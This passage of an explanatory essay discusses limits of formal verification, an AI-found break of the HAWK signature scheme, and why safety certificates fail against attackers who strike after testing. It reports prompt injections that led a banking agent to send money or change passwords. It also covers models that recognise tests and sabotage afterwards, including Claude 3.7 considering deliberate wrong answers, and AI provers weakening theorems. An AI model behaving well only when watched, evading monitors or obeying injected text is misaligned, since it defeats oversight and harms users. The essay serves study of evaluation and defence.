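The theorem also depends on how the program runs. Each test program has a single thread, so it does one thing at a time, and contains all its code in one file. It runs on a model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux, with a fixed amount of memory. The theorem doesn't cover the different machine code that a user gets by compiling the same library for an Intel or Arm chip. It also doesn't cover a web server in which two threads use the library at once, or a function that none of the 239 tests calls.

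### What the 64 MB limit means

An attacker who controls the length of the input can send one longer than the theorem covers. This won't necessarily cause a crash, but the theorem no longer rules one out.

Programs often fail at a particular input size. Suppose a program sets aside 64 bytes of memory for each byte of input and stores the total as a 32-bit number, which can hold values up to 4,294,967,295. For an input one byte short of 64 MB (2²⁶ bytes), the total is 64 × (2²⁶ − 1), or 4,294,967,232, which fits. One more byte brings the total to 2³², which the program stores as 0. It then sets aside no memory and may overwrite other data. A theorem that this program never crashes on inputs under 64 MB could be true, even though an input of exactly 64 MB breaks the program.

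A defender can close this gap by rejecting inputs of 64 MB or more before they reach the library, so that the system itself checks the scope condition. But the check has to measure the data the library receives, after any decompression. Common compression formats can shrink repetitive data about a thousandfold, so an upload of about 65 kilobytes can pass a size check on arrival and then expand to 64 MB.

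The length limit doesn't help with errors that never cause a crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs, which violate the unwritten rules for how a program should behave, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A library that accepts an expired security certificate exits normally, so it satisfies the no-crash theorem.

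### Flaws found in verified software in 2026

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a compression library, and proved it correct in the proof language Lean. One of the main theorems is that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, for any data under one gigabyte. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, published by kirancodes in April 2026, describes setting a Claude agent to attack the library. The agent received the code without its theorems and documentation, so that it would not learn that the code was verified and give up.

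After about 19 hours and 105 million test runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find two flaws elsewhere:

- Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses, had a buffer overflow. When a program requested an enormous block of memory, an addition wrapped round to a small number and the block came out far too small. The runtime was a trusted component, and the flaw affected every version of Lean 4 up to then.
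- The part of lean-zip that reads archive files trusted a size written in the file, so a tiny file could make the program run out of memory. Nobody had proved anything about this part.

The compression theorem is also limited to files that lean-zip's own compressor made. It doesn't cover files written by hand, which an attacker is most likely to send.

In another case, a proof missed a bug because of what its theorem assumed. SP1 Hypercube is a system that runs a program and produces a cryptographic proof that it ran correctly. Its developers and a security firm announced Lean proofs for 62 of its instructions. One of these instructions adds two numbers, sets the last binary digit of the sum to zero, and makes the program jump to the resulting address. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) showed that SP1 didn't set the digit to zero. If the sum is 1,001, the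 program should jump to 1,000, but SP1 keeps 1,001 and then rejects it because it isn't divisible by four. The theorem assumed that the sum was divisible by four, which excluded every case where the omission mattered. According to a comment in the code, this assumption was to be proved later. A standard set of tests, not an AI, exposed the bug. Gunton thinks its practical effect may be small, since compilers almost never produce such jumps.

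AI agents have also found many faulty specifications. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used three sets of agents to audit CLEVER, a benchmark for writing verified programs, and found arguably wrong reference specifications in 80 of its 161 entries. A program could meet such a specification and still be wrong.

People who write specifications increasingly leave that work to language models too. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a model that had to formalise the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The right answer is 45.) The model added the condition that x is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the theorem became true only because it applied to no cases. The paper also cites an agent that wrote formal statements of graduate-level mathematics. Lean accepted 89.5% of them as well formed, but only 60.5% expressed the intended meaning.

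When an AI's only goal is to get a proof accepted, weakening the theorem is often the easiest way to do it, so the AI puts optimisation pressure on the guarantee before any outside attacker does. Google DeepMind's project on the messaging app Signal separated writing the specifications from proving that the code meets them. People guided the writing of the specifications, and the project accepted the agents' proofs only if Lean's checker confirmed them against the approved version (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026, *AlphaProof Code*).

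### What a proof takes away from an attacker

Verified systems keep turning out to have bugs, so a sceptic may conclude that "formally verified" means little. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants to abolish the phrase "formally verified software" and have people name the properties they proved and the parts they trusted without proof. If the proofs are about the compiled program, the compiler no longer has to be trusted, but Keles points out that the models of the processor and of Linux still do, and that both need checking by other means.

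Within the scope of the theorem, though, no input can cause the failure, however clever or well funded the attacker. An attacker who has relied on buffer overflows has to look instead for a flaw in a trusted component, a condition missing from the theorem, or a different kind of harm. The flaws in seL4, lean-zip and SP1 were of these kinds, as were all 16 bugs in the 2017 study.

Defenders have the same list of assumptions as attackers and can focus their effort on it. In seL4, the assembly and boot code on the list come to about 1,540 lines. DeepMind's proofs for Signal are 6.5 million lines long, but they depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, which a team of reviewers can read. Hardware is harder to check because most buyers cannot inspect a processor's design, and a single assumption on the list may cover the whole chip.

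## HAWK: a signature scheme with a stated attack cost

Cryptographers, like the developers of seL4, prove theorems and publish their assumptions. One assumption is that a certain mathematical problem is hard, which nobody knows how to prove. Cryptographers therefore also publish a figure for the computing resources the best known attack requires, which gives their guarantees an explicit attack budget.

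HAWK is a digital signature scheme. A signer uses a private key to sign messages and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signatures. Browsers use signatures to confirm that a website is genuine, and phones use them to reject forged software updates. A large quantum computer could forge most kinds of signature now in use, so in 2022 the US standards agency NIST called for additional schemes that would resist such an attack. HAWK was one of the candidates.

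### The forgery game

Cryptographers define security as a game that no attacker within the budget should win:

1. A referee generates a key pair and gives the attacker the public key.
2. The attacker chooses messages and receives a valid signature for each, and may study every signature before choosing the next message.
3. The attacker wins by producing a valid signature for a message they never submitted.

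NIST's rules specify the security property a signature scheme must have and the access an attacker is given. Designers estimating a scheme's strength may assume that the attacker sees at most 2⁶⁴ signatures, far more than a real attacker is likely to collect. HAWK's designers claimed security under a stricter definition, in which the attacker also wins by producing a new signature on a message that has already been signed.

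In the game above, an honest referee makes the keys. HAWK's designers also claimed security in several games where the attacker may register a public key of their own choosing. *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (Dao, 2026) refuted that claim. The claim fails because HAWK's verification program hardly checks whether a public key is valid.

### What a reduction proves

The usual security proof is a *reduction*. It shows how to take any program that wins the forgery game and build a second program around it that solves a known mathematical problem. The second program acts as the game's referee. It disguises the problem as a public key, answers the requests for signatures, and extracts the solution from the forgery. So if solving the problem takes an infeasible amount of computation, forging signatures does too.

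The guarantee is still conditional, because nobody has proved that such a problem is hard. A proof would also settle whether P equals NP, which is still an open question. The reduction can also weaken the guarantee. If the second program does 2³⁰ times as much work as the forger, and the problem takes at least 2¹²⁸ operations to solve, the reduction guarantees only that forgery takes at least 2⁹⁸ operations.

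HAWK's proof reduces forgery to the "one more short vector problem", in which the solver is given short vectors and must find another. In 2024, researchers found a symmetry that made the original version of the problem trivial, so the designers ruled out answers obtained with that symmetry and adapted the proof. *HAWK* (Bos, Bronchain and colleagues, 2025), the scheme's specification, also acknowledges that efficient methods solve the problem at the key sizes HAWK uses. Nobody knows how to turn such a solution into a forgery. The designers could have used larger keys to make these methods inefficient, but chose not to. They relied on the proof for confidence in the design and on experiments with known attacks for confidence in the key sizes.

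### How the designers estimated the cost

A *lattice* is a regular grid of points, like the corners of the squares on graph paper, in any number of dimensions. A HAWK private key is a set of short arrows that generate such a grid. The public key reveals only the arrows' squared lengths and their inner products, which depend on the angles between them.

In two dimensions, the private key might be the arrows (2, 1) and (3, 2). Their squared lengths are 2² + 1² = 5 and 3² + 2² = 13, and their inner product is 2 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 8. An attacker who sees 5, 13 and 8 has to find two arrows with whole-number coordinates that give the same three values. The arrows (1, 2) and (2, 3) also fit, and would work just as well for signing messages. An attacker could solve this example on paper, but HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions meant for use, has 1,024 dimensions.

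The best attack the designers knew repeatedly finds the shortest vector within a block of β dimensions, which takes roughly 2^(0.292 × β) operations each time. They calculated that attacking HAWK-512 requires β = 452, or about 2¹³² operations per block, and that the whole attack takes 2¹⁵⁰ logic gates. NIST defines this security level by the difficulty of finding a key of the standard cipher AES-128, which takes about 2¹⁴³ gates.

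The figure of 2¹⁵⁰ is the work required by the most efficient known attack. It is therefore an upper bound on the minimum work required by any attack, which is what users need to know.

### The attack of July 2026

HAWK passed two rounds of NIST's review and entered the third in May 2026 as the only lattice-based candidate among nine. According to *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026), NIST's report that month encouraged further analysis of HAWK's lattice problem in the number system the scheme uses.

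van Gent and Pulles (2025) had already shown what an attacker would need. (Pulles is one of HAWK's designers.) A square grid looks the same after a quarter turn, and HAWK's lattice has a great many such symmetries, but the public key hides nearly all of them. If an attacker could write down one more, the number of security bits would halve.

Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a way to compute one. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes several copies of the model working together, with access to the published literature and mathematical software. One researcher, who was not an expert in lattice cryptography, gave occasional advice on managing the project. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible before another made it work. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

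Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, give the details. For HAWK-512, the idea is roughly this:

1. The entries of the private key are polynomials, such as 3 + 2x + 5x². Replacing x with −x gives 3 − 2x + 5x². The same replacement throughout the private key gives a mirror image of it.
2. The attacker knows neither the key nor its mirror image. But the transformation that turns one into the other satisfies equations that the attacker can write down from the public key.
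3. The whole-number solutions of these equations form a new lattice with only 512 dimensions, and the transformation is one of its shortest vectors.
4. Finding it requires blocks of at most 257 dimensions. It supplies the missing symmetry, and the method of van Gent and Pulles then yields a working private key.

Earlier attacks had used a different symmetry, complex conjugation, which doesn't shrink the problem as much. Most of the other ingredients were already in the literature.

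Straznickas and Weis recovered the private keys for two public keys of HAWK-256, a reduced version that the designers had published as a target. Each recovery took a few hours on one 96-core server. The attack still requires far too much computation to run on the full versions.

### What halving the exponent does to the cost

Suppose an attack on a 128-bit scheme now takes 2⁶⁴ operations instead of 2¹²⁸. A machine that performs a trillion operations a second would finish in seven months instead of about 11 billion billion years. Halving the exponent reduces the number of operations to its square root, whereas halving the number itself would have removed only one bit of security.

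For HAWK-512, the smaller block reduces each step from about 2¹³² operations to 2⁷⁵. The total falls by less because the fully proven version of the attack may take about four million steps. The designers' rules of thumb give a lower estimate. All figures in the table are in gates.

| Version | NIST's yardstick | Designers' estimate | New attack, proved method | New attack, rules of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
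| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁴³ | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ | 2⁸¹ |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁷² | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² | 2¹⁴⁷ |

Even the proved method reduces HAWK-512's security by 42 bits. If computers doubled in speed every two years, faster hardware alone would take 84 years to have the same effect.

The stated attack cost also depends on the cost model. Anthropic announced that the cost for HAWK-256 had fallen from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), an analysis on PostQuantum.com, points out that the paper's table doesn't contain this pair. The table lists 2⁶² and 2³⁸ under one cost model, and 2⁷⁴ and 2⁵² under another.

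### Withdrawal the next day

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June 2026 and published it on 28 July. The designers withdrew the scheme the next day. They explain on the project's website, *Hawk*, that the obvious repairs, such as doubling the parameters, would make it uncompetitive. By the lower estimate, HAWK-1024 now has about the strength that HAWK-512 was meant to have, but its signatures are 1,221 bytes, compared with 555 for HAWK-512. Falcon, a lattice scheme that NIST has already selected, has signatures of about 666 bytes at the lower security level.

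The reduction is still a valid theorem and recovering a key still takes exponential time, but the estimate of the best attack did not hold. Two other attacks from the same month suggest that the estimate had been fragile for some time. *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk* (Mureau and Pellet-Mary, 2026) used a different method to cut the block for HAWK-512 to 385 dimensions. An anonymous preprint, later attributed to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, had reached the same dimension about two weeks earlier.

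The guarantee was precise enough for outsiders to refute. The designers had stated how much computation an attack would take and how to count it, and had published code and a smaller target. Anyone can test a recovered key by signing a message with it. Without such a test, checking is slow. Anthropic's other result that day was a faster attack on a version of AES-128 with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. The attack takes too much computation to run, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

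Precise claims also make false alarms easier to expose. In June 2026, four researchers proposed an attack that would recover HAWK keys in polynomial time if four plausible assumptions held. Saarinen spent two days implementing it with AI models. A crucial step succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials on a toy version and in none of 51 trials at twice the size. He traced the problem to one of the assumptions.

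HAWK was not yet in use, so nobody had to replace it. NIST runs its competition to find such flaws before deployment. SIKE, a candidate in an earlier contest, had reached the fourth round when researchers broke it completely in 2022 with an attack that took about an hour on a laptop.

### When the hard problem turns out to be easier

HAWK's lattice problem became faster to solve, but solving it still takes exponential time. A much older assumption in theoretical computer science, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was proved false in October 2026. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting n yes-or-no variables to satisfy a list of conditions on three variables each. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps, and the hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2^(c × n) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI's AI refuted it with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted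 simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

Many theorems show that if the hypothesis is true, some other problem takes at least a certain amount of time to solve. These theorems are still valid, but they no longer give any reason to think those problems are hard. The problems may well be hard, but researchers need new arguments to show it. A cryptographic reduction has the same form and would lose its value in the same way if its assumption proved false.

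A false assumption doesn't always make an attack easy, however. The 3SUM hypothesis was that finding three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero takes about n² steps. Alman and Vassilevska Williams, in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), lowered the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. For a list of a billion numbers, that saves less than 2% of the steps, even with no extra overhead. Someone choosing a key size needs to know how many steps an attack takes at that size, as well as whether the assumption is true.

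### How a stated cost ages

The theorems about seL4 stay true as long as the code and the model of the chip stay the same. A stated attack cost depends on what attackers know, so it can become wrong even if nothing in the system changes. An estimate of the effort needed to get past a language model's safeguards can become outdated in the same way, which is a reason to give such guarantees an expiry date.

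Designers can leave a margin for better attacks. The new attack on AES reaches seven of the cipher's ten rounds, which leaves a margin of three. But an estimate of an attack's difficulty is only as reliable as the search for better attacks has been thorough, and searching now takes much less effort. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate* therefore argues that the danger is greatest for ciphers few experts have examined, such as proprietary ones in industrial equipment. LEA, a standardised cipher for small devices, is one example. The best published attack on 13 of its 24 rounds took 2⁸⁶ operations, and Mythos Preview found one that runs in under an hour on a desktop computer.

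In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that already protects the internet. The weaknesses are in the mathematics and have always existed. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and NIST's new quantum-resistant standards are unaffected.

Anthropic and OpenAI did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. This makes the attacks harder for criminals to copy, but it also prevents outsiders from working out new attack costs, as they could for HAWK. Official warnings on 2 December had not settled how serious the threat was. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the US National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" in its own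 notice, while a joint notice from three federal bodies, including the same agency, found no immediate and widespread threat.

Without a revised figure, users' only option is to move to the new standards. These rest on different mathematics but also depend on estimates of the best known attack. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their move to take several more years but now plan to complete it in the first half of 2027.

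## Passing a safety test when the attacker can wait

HAWK lost its guarantee because somebody found a better attack. A guarantee based on a statistical test can fail without a better attack, if an attacker who already has a way in waits until the test is over to use it. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) calculates how much harm such an attacker can do afterwards.

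### The test and the attacker

An evaluator watches a robot, or a software agent with tools such as a payment system, over a series of episodes. The evaluator defines failure in advance, for example as an unauthorised payment, and each episode either contains a failure or doesn't. The evaluator cannot look inside the system but trusts the record of outcomes. When the record is good enough, the evaluator issues a certificate and stops watching.

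The attacker is an outsider who can change something the system reads, such as a robot's description of its surroundings or the text a tool returns. The system need not be deceptive. The attacker can switch the interference on and off, and still has access after the system is certified.

In one of Singh's robot tests, the evaluator keeps a running score, adding 1.865 points for each episode without a failure and subtracting 1.364 for each episode with one. The system gets its certificate once the score reaches 5.075, so it can pass after three episodes if none has a failure. The points come from comparing two failure rates: 22.5%, the reference rate from earlier runs without an attack, and 88%, the rate the test is meant to rule out. If the true rate stays at 88% or above throughout the test, the chance of a certificate is at most 0.625%.

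Nobody would accept 88% as a safety limit, and Singh chose it only for diagnosis. If the test ran long enough, it would certify any system with a steady failure rate of up to about 58%. But the theorem doesn't depend on this test.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem has five conditions:

- While the attacker is inactive, the evaluator sees exactly what an unattacked system would show.
- The attacker learns of the certificate before the next episode.
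- Nothing that happens later can revoke the certificate.
- Nobody inspects the episodes that follow.
- The attacker still has access and can raise the failure rate.

No test can help against an attacker who waits until the evaluator has issued the certificate and stopped watching. Suppose there are two runs, one with this attacker and one with no attacker, in which every chance event in the surroundings and every random choice by the evaluator turns out the same. The two records are identical up to the certificate. Because the evaluator decides from the record, both systems get the certificate at the same episode, or neither does.

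The argument does not depend on how the evaluator tests. The evaluator may choose each trial based on the last one, or use secret random choices. Any test that rejects the system with the waiting attacker also rejects the clean one.

An evaluator who never certifies anything is safe from this attack but no use to anyone. Singh therefore requires that a clean system pass with at least a certain probability, and obtains a lower limit on the expected number of extra failures:

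> extra failures ≥ H · (v − p) · (1 − g)

Suppose a system runs for H = 40 uninspected episodes after the test, with a failure rate of v = 0.9 when the attacker is active and p = 0.225 when there is no attack. Let g = 0.05 be the largest permitted chance that a clean system misses its certificate. Over the 40 episodes, a clean system would fail 9 times on average and an attacked one 36 times, a difference of 27. If the attacker waits until after the test, the system has at least a 95% chance of getting its certificate, so the attacker can expect to cause at least 0.95 × 27, or about 25.7, extra failures.

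If the evaluator has a fixed number of episodes and stops watching as soon as the system passes, an earlier certificate leaves the attacker more unwatched episodes. Two tests that pass the same share of clean systems can therefore allow different amounts of harm. The evaluator can remove this difference by waiting until the last episode to decide, but that doesn't protect the H episodes of use that follow.

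### Why a stricter test does not help

More testing can rule out smaller rises in the failure rate, but it can take many episodes. In Singh's second robot setting, the reference failure rate is 45%. Suppose the evaluator wants to rule out a rise of one percentage point, to 46%, and still pass a system at the reference rate 95% of the time. With the same 0.625% limit on false certificates, this takes at least about 22,942 episodes on average, whereas Singh's evaluator had 40. The number of episodes needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the rise, so ruling out a rise of ten points takes only about 230.

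After 22,942 episodes, the evaluator would know the failure rate during the test very accurately. But the number of test episodes doesn't appear in the formula, so the attacker could still cause the same number of extra failures after the test. A stricter test reduces the number of extra failures only if it also rejects more clean systems.

The certificate remains valid. It limits the chance of passing a system that fails too often *during the test*, and the waiting attacker's system doesn't fail too often then. As with the image classifiers that received large certified radii for wrong labels, the user is wrong to infer something the certificate doesn't cover.

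### Robots and a banking agent

Singh tried the attack in RoCo, a simulator in which robots work together. A language model controlled two robots packing objects. An episode counted as a failure if the model's commands brought the robots closer together than a set distance, whether or not they touched. The attack suppressed the collision feedback that would normally cause a plan to be rejected.

A simple program decided every four episodes whether to attack. The system got its certificate after the third episode, and the attack began with the fifth. The system failed in 34 of the 36 later episodes that could be scored, compared with 9 of 40 in the earlier runs without an attack. This was a single run, with no unattacked run alongside it. When the program decided only every eight episodes, the system failed in 23 of 30. In the second robot setting it failed in 14 of 31, which is no more than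 the reference rate of 45%, although a later set of clean runs had a failure rate of only 23%. The attack was much weaker in that setting, and the amount of harm depends on how far the attacker can raise the failure rate.

A second experiment provides better evidence because it has a control group. It used the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a test environment for agents that use tools. Singh first ran 48 assessments without attacks, all of which ended in a certificate after 9, 12 or 16 tasks. Singh then continued each assessment in two copies with the same four new tasks. In only one copy, the attacker planted instructions in the text the agent read, telling it to send money to the attacker's account or change the user's password.

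The attacked copies committed 96 violations in 192 tasks, and the unattacked copies committed none in 191. One other unattacked task timed out. Counting it as a violation, to be cautious, gives 1.98 extra violations per four tasks, with a 95% interval from 1.67 to 2.29. This is close to the 2 that the formula gives with H = 4, v = 0.5 and no failures or rejections without an attack.

The agent completed almost as many of its ordinary tasks under attack (129 of 192) as without it (131 of 191), so a customer who checked only whether the job was done would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

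### Hiding the certificate

In these experiments the attacking program had information about when the certificate was issued. Singh also let language models decide when to attack. He gave OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna the test's rules, past results and the goal of causing failures after certification, but did not tell it to wait. In the second robot setting, it left the first 16 episodes alone and attacked all 24 that followed. In another run, it miscounted failures and treated the certificate as not yet issued when it already had been. Anthropic's claude-fable-5-1 refused to take part.

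An evaluator could try to keep the certificate secret. To test this, Singh withheld both the certificate and the results from the attacker, gpt-5.6-luna. Before each banking task, the attacker saw only a note, which read "review" 80% of the time during the assessment and 20% of the time afterwards. Eight uninspected tasks followed the assessment. The attacker caused an average of 2.07 violations per run with these notes, compared with 1.41 when the notes were chosen by coin flip. An attacker who knew exactly when the assessment ended could have caused about 4.

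Secrecy therefore cut the harm roughly in half. The benefit of the notes is less certain because some outcomes were missing. If every missing outcome is counted against the notes, the difference shrinks to 0.28, and its interval includes zero. In 46 sets of runs with no missing outcomes, the difference was 0.93. A program that ignored the notes and always attacked from the eighteenth task onwards caused 1.77 violations per run, which is not clearly fewer than 2.07, so an attacker who knows roughly how long tests last may hardly need the notes.

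### Certificates that the evaluator can revoke

Two of the theorem's conditions no longer hold if the evaluator keeps watching the system after certifying it and can revoke the certificate. Singh's monitor keeps counting failures during use and permanently shuts the system down if there are too many.

The number of extra failures an attacker can cause depends on the monitor's design. If the reference failure rate is 5% and a monitor looks only for a rate of, say, 50%, an attacker who keeps the rate below about 22% will often avoid an alarm for as long as the system runs, so the extra failures grow in proportion to time. Singh's preferred monitor compares the record with many possible failure rates at once. The number of extra failures then grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of episodes, whatever the attacker does. In the first robot setting, the best possible attack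 on this monitor causes 13.7 failures above the reference rate in 100 episodes, compared with 35.2 against a monitor that looks only for a rate of 88% and 65.5 with no monitor.

Singh then tested monitors on the banking agent, with 24 tasks in each run. The attacker, again a language model, had access to the monitor's rule and current score.

| Monitor | Runs stopped | Tasks carried out, of 24 | Violations per run |
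|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 48 | 24.00 | 12.00 |
| Looks for one failure rate | 38 of 48 | 16.69 | 4.71 |
| Looks for many failure rates | 45 of 48 | 12.21 | 3.81 |

The better monitor reduced violations by 68%, and neither monitor raised a false alarm in 48 runs without an attack. But the agent also carried out only 12.21 of its 24 tasks. At the unmonitored rate of one violation for every two tasks, that many tasks would have produced about 6.1 violations. So roughly 5.9 of the 8.2 avoided violations were due to the agent having stopped working, and the other 2.3 to the attacker holding back. A bank that needs all 24 tasks done would have to do the rest some other way.

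Over only 24 tasks, the proved limit allows about 12.4 violations above the reference rate, which is more than the attacker managed without a monitor. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee the reduction in the table, which is purely an experimental result. Singh has published the proofs, so outsiders can check the mathematics, but they can't recalculate the experimental results without the code and episode records, which are unpublished.

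A monitor also has to detect failures correctly, and it reacts only after they happen. Nearly four violations per run got through before the shutdown, so the monitor would be too late if the first one emptied the account.

Occasional surprise inspections take fewer resources than constant monitoring, but they can easily miss a short attack. If an attack lasts one day and the evaluator checks at ten random moments in 100 days, the chance of missing it is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Spreading the same ten checks over a longer period raises that chance further.

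### The Volkswagen defeat device

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed a safety test and then behaved differently on the road. Every car sold in the United States needs a certificate of conformity with emission standards, according to *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, from the California Air Resources Board (CARB). Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars of model years 2009 to 2016 with software, called a *defeat device* in US law, that switched the emission controls fully on only during a test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

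Volkswagen's software recognised the test from the steering wheel position, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The official notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, says these inputs "precisely track" the federal test procedure. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues blame regulators' use of a standard test that measured only tailpipe emissions. They also found a cruder trick in the Fiat 500X, whose emission controls ran only for the first 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started, about as long as many tests.

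A tighter laboratory limit would not have exposed a car that met it only there. Measurements of emissions in ordinary use revealed the scheme. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), raised questions about the cars in 2014. EPA issued its notice in September 2015 and announced a week later that its checks would include screening for defeat devices.

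"Dynamometer testing is just not enough anymore," said Kirill Levchenko, who co-wrote *How They Did It*, in UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests*. A dynamometer is a set of rollers that lets a car drive in place. Outsiders have difficulty reading the software, so ICCT's *Catching defeat devices* proposes a seven-step series of vehicle tests to find suspicious changes in how the emission controls work.

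The Volkswagen case differs from the one in Singh's theorem in two ways. Volkswagen was the manufacturer and could build test recognition into the product, whereas Singh's attacker is an outsider who needs only to know when the testing has ended. Volkswagen could also be punished, and it agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and $1.5 billion in civil settlements. An anonymous attacker who plants text in a payment message has much less reason to fear punishment.

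### When the model itself recognises the test

The adversary could also be the model being tested. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) analyses this as a game between an evaluator and a model that may have goals its developer doesn't want. The model only has to behave as if it were pursuing a goal, which doesn't require consciousness or real desires. Volkswagen's software behaved this way without any reasoning.

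In one hypothetical case, a company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and releases it only if none reveals deliberately insecure code. The company then uses it 10,000 times. If a bad model sabotaged 1% of all tasks regardless of circumstances, its probability of passing every test would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than 1 in 20,000. Passing would therefore be very good evidence against such a model.

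A model that always knows when it is being tested can behave well in all 1,000 tests and sabotage everything afterwards, so passing them provides no evidence about its later behaviour.

In the opposite case, the model cannot tell tests from real use at all, so it must sabotage both at the same rate. A higher rate does more damage if the model is released but makes release less likely. If the model gains nothing from good behaviour, its best choice is to sabotage about one task in 1,000. It then has a 37% chance of passing and, if released, writes about 10 insecure programs in 10,000 uses. Using 2,000 tests would halve both the best sabotage rate and the damage after release, but the model would still have a 37% chance of passing. Realistic tests therefore limit the damage even when they fail to catch the model.

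Most real cases probably lie in between, and the result depends on where the clues are. If one real task in ten contains something that no test could imitate, a model that sabotages only those tasks will pass every test, however many are run, and then sabotage about 1,000 of the 10,000 real tasks. If the clues are in the tests instead, a task without a clue is more likely to be real, so the model may risk sabotage whenever it sees no clue. Some tests will also lack clues, so running more tests can help catch it.

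These are toy models, and Kovařík and colleagues warn against taking the numbers as predictions. The results also depend on the assumption that the evaluator recognises sabotage when it happens. An AI that can write insecure code that looks like an honest mistake doesn't need to recognise when it is being tested.

There is some evidence that models notice tests. In an early example that Kovařík and colleagues reproduce, Claude 3.7 inferred that a biology quiz was checking whether it was safe to release. It considered giving wrong answers to stay below a stated limit, suspected that this was the real test, and answered correctly. But models that notice a test do not necessarily exploit it, and Singh cites experiments from 2026 in which awareness of being tested had only a limited effect on what models did.

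Even so, a good test record cannot show that a model always behaves well. If the model can infer that it is being tested, it may behave well only then, as *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) points out.

The same problem can arise when nobody is acting strategically. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car tested on journeys that include very little snow and then sold to someone who lives in a snowy region. Suppose that snow appears in one test in 10,000 but on half of the owner's journeys, and that one version of the car always fails in snow while another never does. Srivastava's theorem implies that any estimate of the failure rate in use based on 1,000 random tests will be wrong by at least 11 percentage points on average for one of the two versions. An evaluator who thinks of snow can test for it, but it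 is harder to prepare for a condition that nobody has thought of.

### Which deployments meet the conditions

Taken literally, Singh's theorem applies to few language models that companies run on their own computers, because those companies can usually inspect how people use their models and can withdraw them. Singh notes that NIST's risk-management framework calls for monitoring after deployment, and that Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires it from providers of high-risk systems.

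Monitoring, though, helps only if it detects the failure in question. A company that records crashes and customer complaints would have seen little sign of the attack on the banking agent, which still did its ordinary work almost as well as before. That company is effectively not checking for unauthorised payments. A right to revoke the certificate is equally worthless if no observation would lead anyone to use it.

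An attacker can easily keep access after deployment when an agent reads text from strangers. Anyone who can send a bank customer a payment message, or put up a web page that the agent may visit, has access from the day of release onward. They don't need to have influenced the tests.

A closer match would be a machine whose buyer tests its control software once and then leaves it to run. *CORE-RL* (2026) proposes a procedure for such buyers that treats a vendor's control policy as a black box, samples its behaviour under various disturbances, and issues a reliability certificate and the operating conditions it covers. Nobody has yet tried the procedure in a real deployment. Singh's formula would apply if the buyer stopped measuring after the certificate was issued and an attacker could reach the machine's sensors.

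Developers of language models often publish safety claims that fall short of a failure-rate certificate. Singh looked for one safety claim from each of eight developers in documents from January 2025 to August 2026. Three gave a count, such as no successes in 10 attempts at one task for OpenAI's o3-mini. Even if those attempts were independent, a true success rate of 26% would produce that result about one time in twenty. Four gave no number of attempts, and Singh found no suitable document for the eighth developer. The selection is too small to show how developers usually report their tests.

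The theorem doesn't apply to guarantees that cover every later input. The seL4 proof holds for every run of the kernel, so an attacker gains nothing by waiting. Randomised smoothing computes a new certificate for each image. Singh mentions a similar method for robots, CertVLA, which checks the robot's decisions while it is working. An attacker can still look for something these guarantees don't cover, but waiting doesn't make that any easier.

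## Language-model safeguards attacked by testers who adapt

Developers of language models cannot prove that a model will refuse every dangerous request, so they add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse or having a safety classifier read its answers, and have testers attack the result. The testers look for *jailbreaks*, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. They also look for *prompt injections*, which are instructions that an attacker hides in data an AI agent reads, to make the agent act against its user. The attacks on the banking agent in the previous section were prompt injections.

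If the testers find nothing, the safeguards may be strong, or the testers may have used attacks that suited some other defence.

### Twelve published defences

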